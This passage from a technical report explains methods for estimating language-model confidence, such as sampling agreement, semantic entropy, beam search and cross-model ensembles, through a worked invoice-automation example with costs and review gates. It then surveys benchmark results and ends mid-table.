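The share of samples that give the same answer can also serve as that answer's confidence score. For a reasoning model, this avoids the copying problem described above, because the share estimates p(a | x) across many lines of reasoning. If eight of ten readings of an invoice end in the same total, the estimate is 0.8, even if the total has a token probability of 0.99 in every reading.

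Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the reasoning and answer behind it, adjusted for length. The weighted vote was right on 74.1% of the problems, almost the same as the plain count, because the model gave nearly equal adjusted probabilities to all its samples. Plain counting needs only the text of the samples, though software must tell whether two answers are the same. That is easy for an invoice total but hard for a sentence explaining why a supplier disputes a charge.

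### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy extends the idea to free text. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. The software samples k answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups, which measures how evenly the answers spread across them:

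H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the groups, where p is a group's share of the samples

Suppose the company asks when an invoice is due and samples ten one-sentence answers. Seven mean 14 March, two mean 14 April and one means 28 March. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

The nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If the ten sentences were all worded differently and the software skipped the grouping, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, even if every sentence gave the same date.

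If all ten answers give the same wrong date, there is one group with p = 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. The misread German invoice would produce this result. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a model that names the target of a cancer drug correctly in some samples and gives a closely related mutation in others. They say the method does not help with errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

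A model's wrong answers often vary from one sample to the next. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per trivia question from a 30-billion-parameter model. The ten answers had an average of 1.9 distinct meanings on questions the model got right and 3.9 on those it got wrong.

Semantic entropy describes the question, while a gate has to score one answer. In the example it is 0.80 whether the software would release 14 March or 14 April. It can also put questions in a misleading order. A five-to-five split has an entropy of 0.69, lower than the 0.80 of the seven-two-one split, although its leading answer has less support. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, describe a measure tied to a particular answer y*:

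dissimilarity = average of 1 − s(yᵢ, y*) over the samples yᵢ

The function s rates the similarity of two answers from 0 to 1. If s is 1 when the answers have the same meaning and 0 otherwise, 14 March has a dissimilarity of 0.3, 14 April has 0.8, and each answer in the five-to-five split has 0.5. This measure suits a gate better, but it too needs recalibration on labelled answers before it can be read as a probability of error.

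#### Weighted and frequency-only versions

The calculation above uses only the frequency of each answer, a version that Farquhar and colleagues call discrete. In the weighted version, the software adds up the length-adjusted probabilities of the samples in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. If the seven samples for 14 March each have a length-adjusted probability of 0.5 and the other three each have 0.3, the shares become 0.80, 0.14 and 0.07, and the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.64. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly, so a company that receives only text, without probabilities, can count samples with little loss in performance.

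Scores from different versions are not interchangeable. The 2023 formula of Kuhn and colleagues averages −ln p over the groups, counting each group once however many samples it holds. This gives 1.42 for the seven-two-one split. Pishehvar and colleagues divide the frequency-only entropy by ln k so that it runs from 0 to 1, and the same split scores 0.35. They intend this to make scores comparable across values of k, but a hundred samples split in the same proportions would score 0.17. A threshold is therefore valid only for the version and the k that the company used to set it.

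### Grouping answers by meaning

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each entailed the other in the context of the question, as judged by a small language model trained on entailment. Each new answer needs checking against only one member of each existing group. On 300 answers that they labelled by hand, the model's judgements were 92.7% accurate for trivia and 95.5% for questions about a passage.

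The cost of a grouping error depends on whether the software splits compatible answers or merges conflicting ones. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The software put these compatible answers in separate groups, so the entropy was high. A gate would send such an answer to review, which costs $2 in the invoice example. If the software instead merges 14 March with 14 April, the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.33, and if it merges all three dates, to zero. The gate then automates an answer that three of the ten samples contradict, and a wrong payment costs $50.

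Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured both kinds of error on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. A general-purpose sentence encoder, which turns text into a list of numbers so that software can compare meanings, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other because they differed only in the key fact. Entailment models made the opposite mistake, giving an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence about the capital of France.

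Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder on answers that a language model had sampled for the same question. They trained it to place pairs of correct answers close together and to place correct and wrong answers further apart. Replacing the encoder in existing methods with this one improved the results in 120 of 126 comparisons. Its training labels came from another language model, so it may have learned that model's mistakes about which answers were correct.

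A company can avoid much of the problem with dates, amounts and account numbers by converting them to a standard form and comparing them with ordinary code. Pishehvar and colleagues similarly extracted a short answer from each sample before grouping them.

### Temperature, number of samples and peaked distributions

Software can divide the model's raw output for each token by a temperature T before sampling, as in temperature scaling, but here the division changes which answers the model produces. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. At temperatures near zero, every sample is the same, so agreement among samples provides no information.

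Kuhn and colleagues got their best results on trivia questions at a temperature of 0.5. Higher temperatures made the samples more varied but less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and found that such settings made little difference. Only Farquhar and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, so neither finding can be safely assumed to hold for another model.

Farquhar and colleagues also used nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities total a set amount, here 0.9, and discards the rest. That setting is risky for a strict gate. If only one digit of an invoice total is uncertain and the model gives its most likely value a probability of 0.92, the software keeps only that value and all ten samples agree. The estimate then omits the 8% chance of another digit, which is higher than the company's break-even error rate of 5%.

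A small set of samples gives only a rough estimate of how often the model gives an answer. An answer the model gives 10% of the time is missing from 35% of sets of ten samples and from 59% of sets of five. If the threshold is 95% agreement, all ten samples in a set must agree, and an answer the model gives just 80% of the time will still be unanimous in 11% of sets. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples are often enough, but they judged this by AUROC, not at a strict threshold.

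Ten samples also cost about ten times as much as one. At a cent per reading, that is ten cents per invoice, which is little compared with a $2 review. The cost matters more when the alternative is a larger model rather than a review. Pishehvar and colleagues calculate that if a small model samples ten answers to each question and sends 30% of questions to a larger model, this saves money only if the larger model costs more than 10/(1 − 0.3), or 14.3, times as much per answer as the small one.

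The distribution over short answers is often peaked, with most of the probability on one or two strings. When Fadeeva and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from a model with four billion parameters, 30–50% of the samples for short answers repeated an earlier one. If the interface returns token probabilities, a repeat adds no information, because the software already has the probability of that string. If it returns only text, the software has to estimate the probability from the repeats. Training that rewards only correctness makes distributions more peaked, as described above, so it can lead all the samples to agree on a wrong answer as well as on a right one.

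### Beam search

Fadeeva and colleagues replace random sampling with beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the k most probable at each step. It ends with k different answers b₁ … bₖ and their probabilities. The software then computes the dissimilarity of the chosen answer y* with each alternative weighted by its probability:

wᵢ = p(bᵢ | x) / Σ p(bⱼ | x)

dissimilarity = Σ wᵢ [1 − s(bᵢ, y*)]

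In one example, only two of five random samples name Michael Jackson as the singer of "Thriller", while beam search gives that answer a confidence of 0.58. In another, a model names Canberra as the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, when the capital is Melbourne. All five random samples give this wrong answer, and beam search gives it a confidence of 0.90. Beam search estimates the model's distribution more accurately than random sampling does, but it cannot correct errors in that distribution.

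They also compare the errors of the two estimates. The beam search estimate is wrong only because it leaves out answers outside the beam. If the beam holds a share m of the total probability, and the average dissimilarity of answers inside the beam differs by D from that of answers outside it, the error is (1 − m)D. Random sampling with k samples has a typical error of σ/√k, where σ is the standard deviation of dissimilarity across the model's answers. Beam search is more accurate when (1 − m)D is smaller than σ/√k.

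From this they derive a rule that beam search always beats random sampling when m exceeds 1 − 1/(2√k), or 0.842 for ten beams, a condition that 22.7% of the trivia questions met. The rule does not follow, because it uses the largest possible value of σ and a guarantee would need the smallest. For example, if the beam holds 90% of the probability, every answer in it agrees with y* and every answer outside it disagrees, then beam search is off by 0.10, while random sampling with ten samples has a typical error of 0.095. The support for beam search therefore comes from their experiments, where it consistently did better on six sets of questions with answers of at most 20 tokens. Beam search also requires token probabilities and control over how the model generates text.

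### Predicting semantic entropy from one pass

A company with access to a model's activations can avoid repeated sampling once the system is running. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe to predict from a hidden state whether a question would have high or low semantic entropy. For each training question, they generated one answer and stored a hidden state, then sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and computed their semantic entropy. They set the boundary between high and low so that the entropies in each group were as close as possible to that group's average.

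Training the probe doesn't require correct answers, so the company could use thousands of invoices that no clerk has checked. The probe can use the hidden state at the end of the answer, or at the end of the question before the model generates anything. On unfamiliar question sets, these probes detected errors better than probes trained directly on correctness, but they did not match full sampling.

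Probes trained to predict entropy also miss errors that the model makes consistently. If the model misreads a German invoice the same way in all ten samples, the invoice enters the training data as a low-entropy case, and the probe learns to treat it as safe.

### Kinds of ensemble

Repeated samples come from one set of weights, and an ensemble compares different ones. Ensembles vary in how much their members share.

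Software can create perturbed copies of a model by adding random noise inside its network as it generates, then compare the results. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) warn in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* that such copies may stay so close to the original that they agree with it even where it is wrong.

Low-rank fine-tunes start from the same trained model and add a separate small update to each copy. In each copy, a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices and training changes only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank-8 update, training adjusts about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The copies can differ in what they learned from fine-tuning, but they share everything the base model learned beforehand.

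Deep ensembles consist of networks trained separately from different random starting weights, usually on the same data. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classes both deep and low-rank ensembles as expensive methods that need access to the weights. It lists full training as a requirement for deep ensembles and fine-tuning for low-rank ones. Kuhn and colleagues expected that an ensemble would probably improve their method, but noted that training several large models is often prohibitively expensive.

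A company can avoid the cost of training several models by using ones that different developers have already trained. These models differ in training data, starting weights and post-training, and the company can compare their answers using text alone. Hamidieh and colleagues used five open models of seven to nine billion parameters, from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Models from different developers are still not fully independent. If several developers trained mostly on English-language documents, their models may all read the full stop in 1.250 as a decimal point, even where it separates thousands.

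### Voting and disagreement

An organisation can use several answers to choose one by vote, or to decide whether to trust an answer it already has. Suppose its usual model reads an invoice total as 12,500.00 and two others read 1,250.00. A vote would change the answer to 1,250.00. If the organisation uses a disagreement score instead, it keeps 12,500.00 but assigns that answer lower confidence, so the gate sends the invoice to a clerk.

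Voting can do harm when the models differ in quality, since two weak models can outvote a strong one that is right. If disagreement were instead used to send answers to review, the same split would only lead to a review. The two methods can also be combined, with the vote choosing the answer and the size of the majority setting the score. An evaluation must then report the accuracy of the voted answers separately from how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, because more accurate answers might let the gate automate more of them even if the score separates them no better than before.

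### Within-model and cross-model uncertainty

Hamidieh and colleagues score the answers of one reference model by comparing them with answers from other models. Let S_within be the average similarity between two answers from the reference model, and S_across the average similarity between an answer from the reference model and one from another model. They define

- within-model uncertainty = 1 − S_within
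- cross-model disagreement = S_within − S_across
- total uncertainty = within-model uncertainty + cross-model disagreement = 1 − S_across

Subtracting S_across from S_within adjusts for a reference model whose own answers vary a lot between samples. The table applies the formulas to one reference model and one other model, where two answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise.

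| Reference model's answers | Other model's answers | Within-model | Cross-model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all A | all A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all A | all B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% A, 20% B, 10% C | the same proportions | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 70% A, 20% B, 10% C | all A | 0.46 | −0.16 | 0.30 |

In the second row, the reference model repeats one answer and another model contradicts it, a case that self-consistency misses. In the last row, the second model supports the leading answer, so the cross-model term is negative and lowers the total. S_within cancels in the sum, so the total depends only on how closely the reference model's answers match those of the other models. Taking two samples from each of five models uses about as much compute as taking ten from one model of similar size, and Hamidieh and colleagues used a total of ten samples for most of their comparisons.

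The choice of similarity function matters as much here as in grouping. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest comparing sentence encodings, but in tests by Hoche and colleagues, a measure of this kind gave contradictory answers a similarity of 0.91. The other models should give varied but plausible answers. The company should give more weight to the models it has more reason to trust, though equal weights suit models of similar accuracy.

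Hamidieh and colleagues call the within-model term aleatoric and the cross-model term epistemic, and *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) likewise treats semantic entropy as aleatoric. These labels are imprecise, because the within-model term can also reflect missing knowledge, which is epistemic. For example, a model with no information about a supplier's payment terms may give a different date each time. Farquhar and colleagues also attribute the errors that semantic entropy detects to a lack of knowledge.

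### Collaborative Entropy

Collaborative Entropy scores a whole group of models instead of one reference model. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, sort the samples from all K models into one shared set of groups. Let pᵢ be the distribution of model i's answers over these groups, Hᵢ its semantic entropy, wᵢ its weight, and p̄ the weighted average of the distributions. Then

Collaborative Entropy = (1/K) Σ Hᵢ + Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

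KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/p̄) summed over the groups, which is zero when a model's distribution matches the average. The first term is high when each model's answers vary between samples, and the second is high when the models' distributions differ from one another. If two equally weighted models each give the same answer every time, but their answers differ, the first term is 0 and the second is ln 2, or about 0.69.

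With equal weights, the formula reduces to the entropy of p̄, which a company could also estimate by pooling equal numbers of samples from each model and computing ordinary semantic entropy. The separate terms still help explain a high score. If the first is high and the second low, the question may have several reasonable answers, with each model giving a similar mix of them. If the first is low and the second high, at least one confident model is wrong, or the question is ambiguous and the models are answering different readings of it. The score is zero only if every model always gives answers with the same meaning, and that shared answer can still be wrong.

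Sun and colleagues tested the measure on small samples of trivia questions with three models of seven to eight billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the within-model term alone. But when they withheld the least certain answers, adding the cross-model term did not change the accuracy of the remaining answers at any withholding rate they tested. They also report that withholding 5% of answers raised accuracy from 37.5% to 43.7%, which is impossible, because accuracy would have reached only 39.5% even if every withheld answer had been wrong. The test is therefore weak evidence that the cross-model term would help a gate.

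### Questions with many valid answers

All these measures treat a difference in meaning as a sign of possible error. This makes sense for an invoice total but not for a summary of a long complaint. One model may always lead with the late delivery and another with the damaged goods. Both summaries can be accurate, yet the second row of the table applies and the cross-model term is at its maximum. Hamidieh and colleagues found this problem with news summaries and concluded that cross-model disagreement works best on questions with a single correct answer.

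Breaking a long text into separate claims reduces the problem. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 factual claims from GPT-4-generated biographies of 21 people. For each claim, a model generated questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of the new answers together with the original claim. For the complaint, the software could prompt the models separately for when the goods arrived and whether they were damaged, then compare their answers to each question. This checks the facts in a summary, but not whether the summary omits something important.

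## What agreement can add in theory

The company in the invoice example already has a score for each answer. Ten more samples or a second model are worth paying for only if their agreement provides information that the score doesn't.

### Two definitions of sufficiency

Let Y be 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, S the model's score, and A an extra signal, such as whether a second model agrees. In the strong form, the score is sufficient if

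P(Y = 1 | S, A) = P(Y = 1 | S)

for every combination of S and A that occurs. Among invoices with the same score, those where the second model agrees are then correct exactly as often as those where it differs. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use the same condition to ask whether a human expert's judgement adds anything to an algorithm's prediction.

The practical form concerns money. Let L(S) be the lowest expected cost per answer that any gate can achieve using the score alone, and L(S, A) the lowest it can achieve using both signals. The score is sufficient within a margin δ if

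L(S) − L(S, A) ≤ δ

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value of extra information in the same way, as the gain in the best achievable payoff when a signal is added to an agent's existing decisions. For a gate, the baseline should be the score and not just the decision to automate or review. Otherwise the second model would get credit for information already in the score. The gain is never negative, because a decision-maker can ignore a useless signal, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out. The margin should therefore be at least the extra signal's cost per answer.

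The strong form implies the practical one, but the practical form can hold when the strong one fails. Suppose invoices with a score of 0.80 are correct 85% of the time when a second model agrees and 60% of the time when it differs. The strong form fails because accuracy depends on agreement. But with a threshold of 0.95, the gate sends all these invoices to review whether or not the models agree, so the second model saves no reviews at this score.

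The strong form can also be written in terms of log-loss, which penalises a stated probability p by −ln p if the answer is correct and by −ln(1 − p) if it is wrong. The lowest expected log-loss achievable from the score alone is the conditional entropy H(Y | S), and with both signals it is H(Y | S, A). The difference is the conditional mutual information:

I(Y; A | S) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, A)

This is zero exactly when the strong form holds. Log-loss is the more sensitive test because it changes whenever the probability of being correct changes, while the gate's cost changes only if some answers cross the threshold.

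### Why a calibrated score can leave information out

Suppose 1,000 invoices each have a score of 0.95 and the model has read 950 of them correctly, so the score is perfectly calibrated. A second model then reads the same invoices.

| Second model | First model correct | First model wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | 930 | 30 | 3.1% |
| differs | 20 | 20 | 50% |

With the costs used earlier, 0.95 is the break-even point, so automating all 1,000 invoices and reviewing all 1,000 both cost $2,500. If the gate automates the 960 invoices where the models agree and reviews the other 40, errors cost $1,500 and reviews cost $100. The second model saves $900, or 90 cents per invoice, before subtracting the cost of running it. Knowing whether the models agree reduces the lowest expected log-loss from 0.1985 to 0.1612, so the conditional mutual information is about 0.037 nats.

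Comparing accuracy cannot settle whether a second opinion is useful. The second model here is no more accurate than the first. They both read the same 930 invoices correctly, and the second correctly reads at most 20 that the first gets wrong, so its accuracy is between 93% and 95%. Replacing the first model with the second would gain nothing, but using them together cuts the cost by more than a third. Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern in a hospital emergency department. For patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, a standard risk score was arguably more accurate than physicians at identifying who needed admission, but the physicians' decisions still contained information that the score lacked.

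Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study the general problem. One of their examples is a calibrated score that gives a group of people a 60% chance of cancer, although some of them have a 100% chance and the rest 20%. The loss from giving one score to cases with different true probabilities is called the grouping loss. For scoring rules such as the Brier score and log-loss,

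expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Recalibration removes only the first term. To estimate part of the second, the grouping loss, an evaluator can divide cases with the same score into groups and compare the groups' accuracy. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the loss explained by these groups is a lower bound on the full grouping loss. If the groups are "agrees" and "differs" and the scoring rule is log-loss, the lower bound equals I(Y; A | S). They found grouping loss in pretrained image and language networks, notably on data unlike the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the idea to the confidence scores of language models.

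In principle, one model's confidence score can be enough to decide whether to automate its answer. If the score equalled the true probability that the answer is correct given everything on the invoice, no other model reading the same invoice could improve on it. A clerk could still improve on it by phoning the supplier, because the call adds information that isn't on the invoice. But this standard is very demanding, because a clear scan has only one right reading, and the ideal score would therefore be close to 1 for a correct answer and close to 0 for a wrong one. A model that could produce such scores would have the information it needed to avoid most of its errors.

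### When agreement adds nothing

At a given score, the value of agreement depends on how much more often the second model agrees with correct answers than with wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds of being correct after agreement = odds at that score × P(agree | correct) / P(agree | wrong)

In the table, the odds that the first model's answer is correct start at 19 to 1. The second model agrees with 97.9% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so its agreement raises the odds to 31 to 1. If it instead agreed with 96% of each (912 of the 950 correct answers and 48 of the 50 wrong ones), the models would still agree on 960 invoices. But the first model would be wrong on 5% of those and on 5% of the 40 where the models differ, so agreement would add nothing.

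Agreement can also look useful only because it correlates with the score. Suppose 1,000 clean invoices have a score of 0.98 and 1,000 smudged ones have a score of 0.60, and both scores are calibrated. A second model agrees with the first on 95% of the clean invoices and 50% of the smudged ones, whether or not the first model is right. When all the invoices are pooled, the error rate is 15% where the models agree and 37% where they differ. But the error rate is 2% on clean invoices and 40% on smudged ones regardless of agreement, so agreement adds no information beyond the score. An evaluator who reports only the pooled figures would wrongly conclude that the company needs the second model.

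The same mistake can occur on a smaller scale if the evaluator groups scores into wide bins. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that binning inflates the grouping loss, because it treats answers with different scores as if they had the same score. If a bin runs from 0.90 to 0.99, agreement may separate the answers near 0.99 from those near 0.90, which the original score could already do.

### The limit of repeated sampling

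The share of samples that give an answer estimates the model's probability p of giving it. With k samples, the typical error is √[p(1 − p)/k], which shrinks towards zero as k grows. Even unlimited sampling would therefore reveal only the model's full answer distribution.

That can still be useful for a reasoning model because of the copying problem described earlier. But once the company knows the distribution well, further samples add almost nothing.

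If the model always reads 1.250 as 1.25, the share of samples with that reading is 100% after ten samples and after ten thousand. If it gives this wrong reading 95% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten samples all agree on it. With a thousand samples, the share will usually be within a percentage point of 95%, which precisely measures how often the model gives the wrong answer.

Voting can lower accuracy. Suppose a model chooses between two readings and picks the right one 40% of the time. A majority vote of 11 samples is then right about 25% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 2%. More votes help on questions where the right answer is the model's most likely one and hurt otherwise.

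Other models can reveal such an error because their answers follow different distributions. Hamidieh and colleagues derive their cross-model term from the distance between the reference model and an ideal model whose answers follow the true distribution. Nobody has the ideal model, so they use an average over the available models instead. If all of those also read 1.250 as 1.25, the estimated distance is zero. An ensemble is therefore less useful the more its members share the same errors.

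### The limit set by shared errors

Suppose m models each estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and the company averages the estimates. Let each model's error have variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error adds up m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each divided by m²:

Var(average) = [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²]/m² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

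With ρ = 0.6 and five models, the factor in brackets is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, so averaging removes 32% of the variance. With uncorrelated errors, it would remove 80%. With ρ = 0.6, no number of models could remove more than 40%, and five models achieve four-fifths of that. Averaging also does not reduce a bias that all the models share, so if each one overstates the probability by 0.04 on average, their mean does too.

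#### Saturation in ensembles of language models

The formula covers averages of numbers. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a corresponding limit for models that answer true or false. They use a Gaussian copula, which separates how often each model is wrong from how strongly the errors occur together. For each question, model j has a hidden value

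Zⱼ = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ

where U is common to all the models, ξⱼ is specific to one, and all of these are independent standard normal variables. The model is wrong when Zⱼ falls below a cutoff chosen to match its error rate ε. A low U represents a question that is hard for every model.

Once U is fixed, the errors are independent, so in a very large ensemble the share of wrong models settles at a value that depends only on U. The majority is wrong whenever that share exceeds one half, which happens with probability

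error floor = Φ[Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ]

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If each model is wrong on 5% of questions, the floor is 0.1% for ρ = 0.3, 1.7% for ρ = 0.6 and 4.1% for ρ = 0.9. No other way of combining the answers does better under these assumptions, in which every model is equally accurate and the correct answer is equally likely to be true or false.

The ρ in this result is the correlation between the models' hidden values, whereas the ρ in the variance formula is the correlation between their errors. With ε = 5% and a hidden correlation of 0.6, the correlation between two models' errors is only about 0.27. Readers comparing published error correlations have to check which of the two each study reports.

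The floor also applies to an ensemble that must answer every question, whereas a gate can send some to review. Under the same assumptions, with ρ = 0.6 and ε = 5%, when 95% of a very large ensemble agree on an answer, that answer is wrong only about 0.3% of the time. Shared difficulty therefore limits a gate less than it limits a vote. This result depends on the copula being right about the rare cases in which nearly every model is wrong. A common misconception, such as the one about the decimal point, could make those cases more frequent than a normal distribution implies. However, a gate may do better on open questions, because two wrong models may give different answers and the gate can detect the disagreement, whereas on a true-or-false question they must agree.

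Turkmen and colleagues fitted the copula to 12 models' answers to 8,366 true-or-false medical questions. The average hidden correlation was 0.55, and the fitted copula closely reproduced how often several models were wrong at once. The error rate of their best selection method fell to 16.3% with five models and did not improve with more. That plateau is weaker support for the theorem than it seems, because their method learns a separate decision for every pattern of answers. Twelve models have 4,096 possible patterns, too many to estimate well from about 6,700 questions. They acknowledge that this makes large ensembles perform worse.

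They also show that it is a mistake to choose models only for how much they differ. A model that contradicted the first on every true-or-false question would differ from it as much as possible, but its answers would add no information because the company could work them out from the first model's. In their tests, a rule that penalised overlap too heavily picked weak models early and did worse than one that measured the information each new model added.

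### Large networks as implicit ensembles

An ensemble may also add little because a large network already does some of the same averaging internally. Each layer of a wide network sums the contributions of many units, much as an ensemble averages its members' outputs.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a version of this for a simplified network with random, fixed features, where training adjusts only the final layer. Their networks are overparameterized, meaning they have more features than training examples and can fit the data exactly. Without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the average of infinitely many such networks makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. With a small amount of regularisation, the predictions are approximately the same. A finite ensemble is also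 close to a single network with the same total number of parameters.

Dern and colleagues also show that, in their setting, disagreement between ensemble members measures the expected squared gap between a finite network and the infinitely wide one, or roughly how much the prediction would change if the network were larger. This agrees with experiments on image classifiers by Abe and colleagues in 2022. Many researchers instead read disagreement as a sign of too little training data, but on this account it could be low on an unfamiliar invoice simply because a larger network would make the same prediction.

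Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reaches a related conclusion by considering several ensembles, each treated as one model. Suppose that, for one unfamiliar invoice, 60% of the small networks that a training procedure can produce would read the total as A and 40% as B. Two networks picked at random would disagree 48% of the time. But if each model is the average of 100 such networks, it gives A a probability close to 0.60, typically within 0.05, and two such models barely differ. Mathematically,

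total disagreement among networks = disagreement between ensembles + disagreement within ensembles

and as the ensembles grow, the first term on the right goes to zero. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse and suggests that something similar happens as single networks get wider.

He tested the first part by training 24 image classifiers and regrouping them into fewer, larger ensembles. The larger ensembles disagreed less with each other on unfamiliar images, and their disagreement became a modestly worse way to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones. For the second part, he trained sets of ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, then showed them pictures of clothing. Making the networks 128 times wider cut average disagreement on the clothing from 0.228 to 0.110, while accuracy on digits stayed about the same.

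Disagreement still separated clothing from digits as the networks got wider. The AUROC rose slightly, from 0.82 to 0.85, because disagreement fell even faster on digits than on clothing. But the overall fall matters for a gate that sends items for review when disagreement exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, average disagreement on clothing would be above it for the narrowest networks and below it for the widest. An organisation that moves to larger models therefore has to set the threshold again.

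Kirsch also extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by masking different parts of it, and their disagreement came close to that of ten separately trained networks. This fits the idea of an implicit ensemble, but he says it does not prove that averaging causes the collapse. None of these tests used language models. The proofs also concern networks that are trained on the same data and differ only by chance, so they apply less directly to models from different developers, which may have learned different things.

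If the argument carries over to large language models, it gives one reason to rely on a single model. In the 60–40 example, each averaged model still gives A a probability of only 0.60, so a gate that uses this probability can send the invoice to review without a second model. But a gate that compares only the models' most likely answers would count their agreement on A as evidence that A is correct.

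Larger models may also agree more often just because they make the same errors. Suppose the company replaces the second model in the 1,000-invoice example with one that agrees with 945 of the 950 correct answers and 45 of the 50 wrong ones. Agreement rises from 96% to 99%, but the error rate among the answers they agree on rises from 3.1% to 4.5%. Disagreement now flags only 5 of the 50 errors instead of 20, and the saving falls from $900 to $225.

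## Benchmarks of confidence methods on one model

Before paying for a second model, the company needs to know how good a confidence score it can get from the first. Researchers have compared many confidence methods on the same models and questions, but their rankings conflict, and few measured how many answers could be automated under a strict gate.

### Scores from a single response

Tao and colleagues tested 80 models, from 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law. They took three confidence scores from each response: the average token log-probability, the confidence the model stated as a number, and a separate model's rating of how hesitant the wording was. Averaged over all the models, the hesitation rating had the best AUROC and ECE, each about 10% better than the next-best method's.

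That result may be weak evidence about a well-built token score, because Tao and colleagues averaged the log-probability over the whole response, including the brief reasoning the prompt asked for, although the answer was one of a few listed options. In Alves and Vermeersch's test of a small model on reading comprehension, the average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.80 over the answer's tokens but only 0.64 over everything the model generated, about four-fifths of which was formatting and explanation. Scoring only the chosen option might have helped Tao and colleagues less, because their models reasoned first and the copying problem would have applied.

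The hesitation rating also needs another model to read every response. Tao and colleagues used Llama 4 Maverick and checked its ratings only in a small experiment.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that confidence expressed in words did worst. They tested 24 methods that need only a model's text, using Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Each model answered 500 questions from each of four sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts), CoQA (conversations about a passage) and TruthfulQA (multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions). On the first three, confidence expressed in words in a single response had an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for confidence given as a number. Wang and Zhang converted the words to numbers with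 a fixed mapping, whereas Tao and colleagues had a model interpret them in context. Duan and colleagues had already shown that a fixed mapping can fit a particular model badly.

The best single-response method in Wang and Zhang's tests was a prompt for several candidate answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities that sum to 1. This distribution prompt had an average AUROC of 0.77 and an ECE of 0.14, compared with an ECE of 0.23 for a prompt that asked only for a confidence number. It may work because the model has to consider alternatives before giving probabilities.

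A more accurate model does not necessarily have better confidence scores. Tao and colleagues found that the largest Qwen3 model, in its reasoning mode, answered 67% of the questions correctly, about 15 percentage points below GPT-4.1, but its confidence scores were among the best with all three methods. AUROC was over 10% higher in mathematics, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology, so a company that reads both invoices and contracts can't assume that a confidence score tested on one will work on the other. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware usually changed the results by less than 5%.

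### What repeated sampling adds

Wang and Zhang also tested methods that sample five responses at a temperature of 1. The table gives AUROCs for three of the methods, averaged over the three open-ended question sets.

| Model | Distribution prompt, one response | Semantic entropy, five samples | Distribution prompt, averaged over five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
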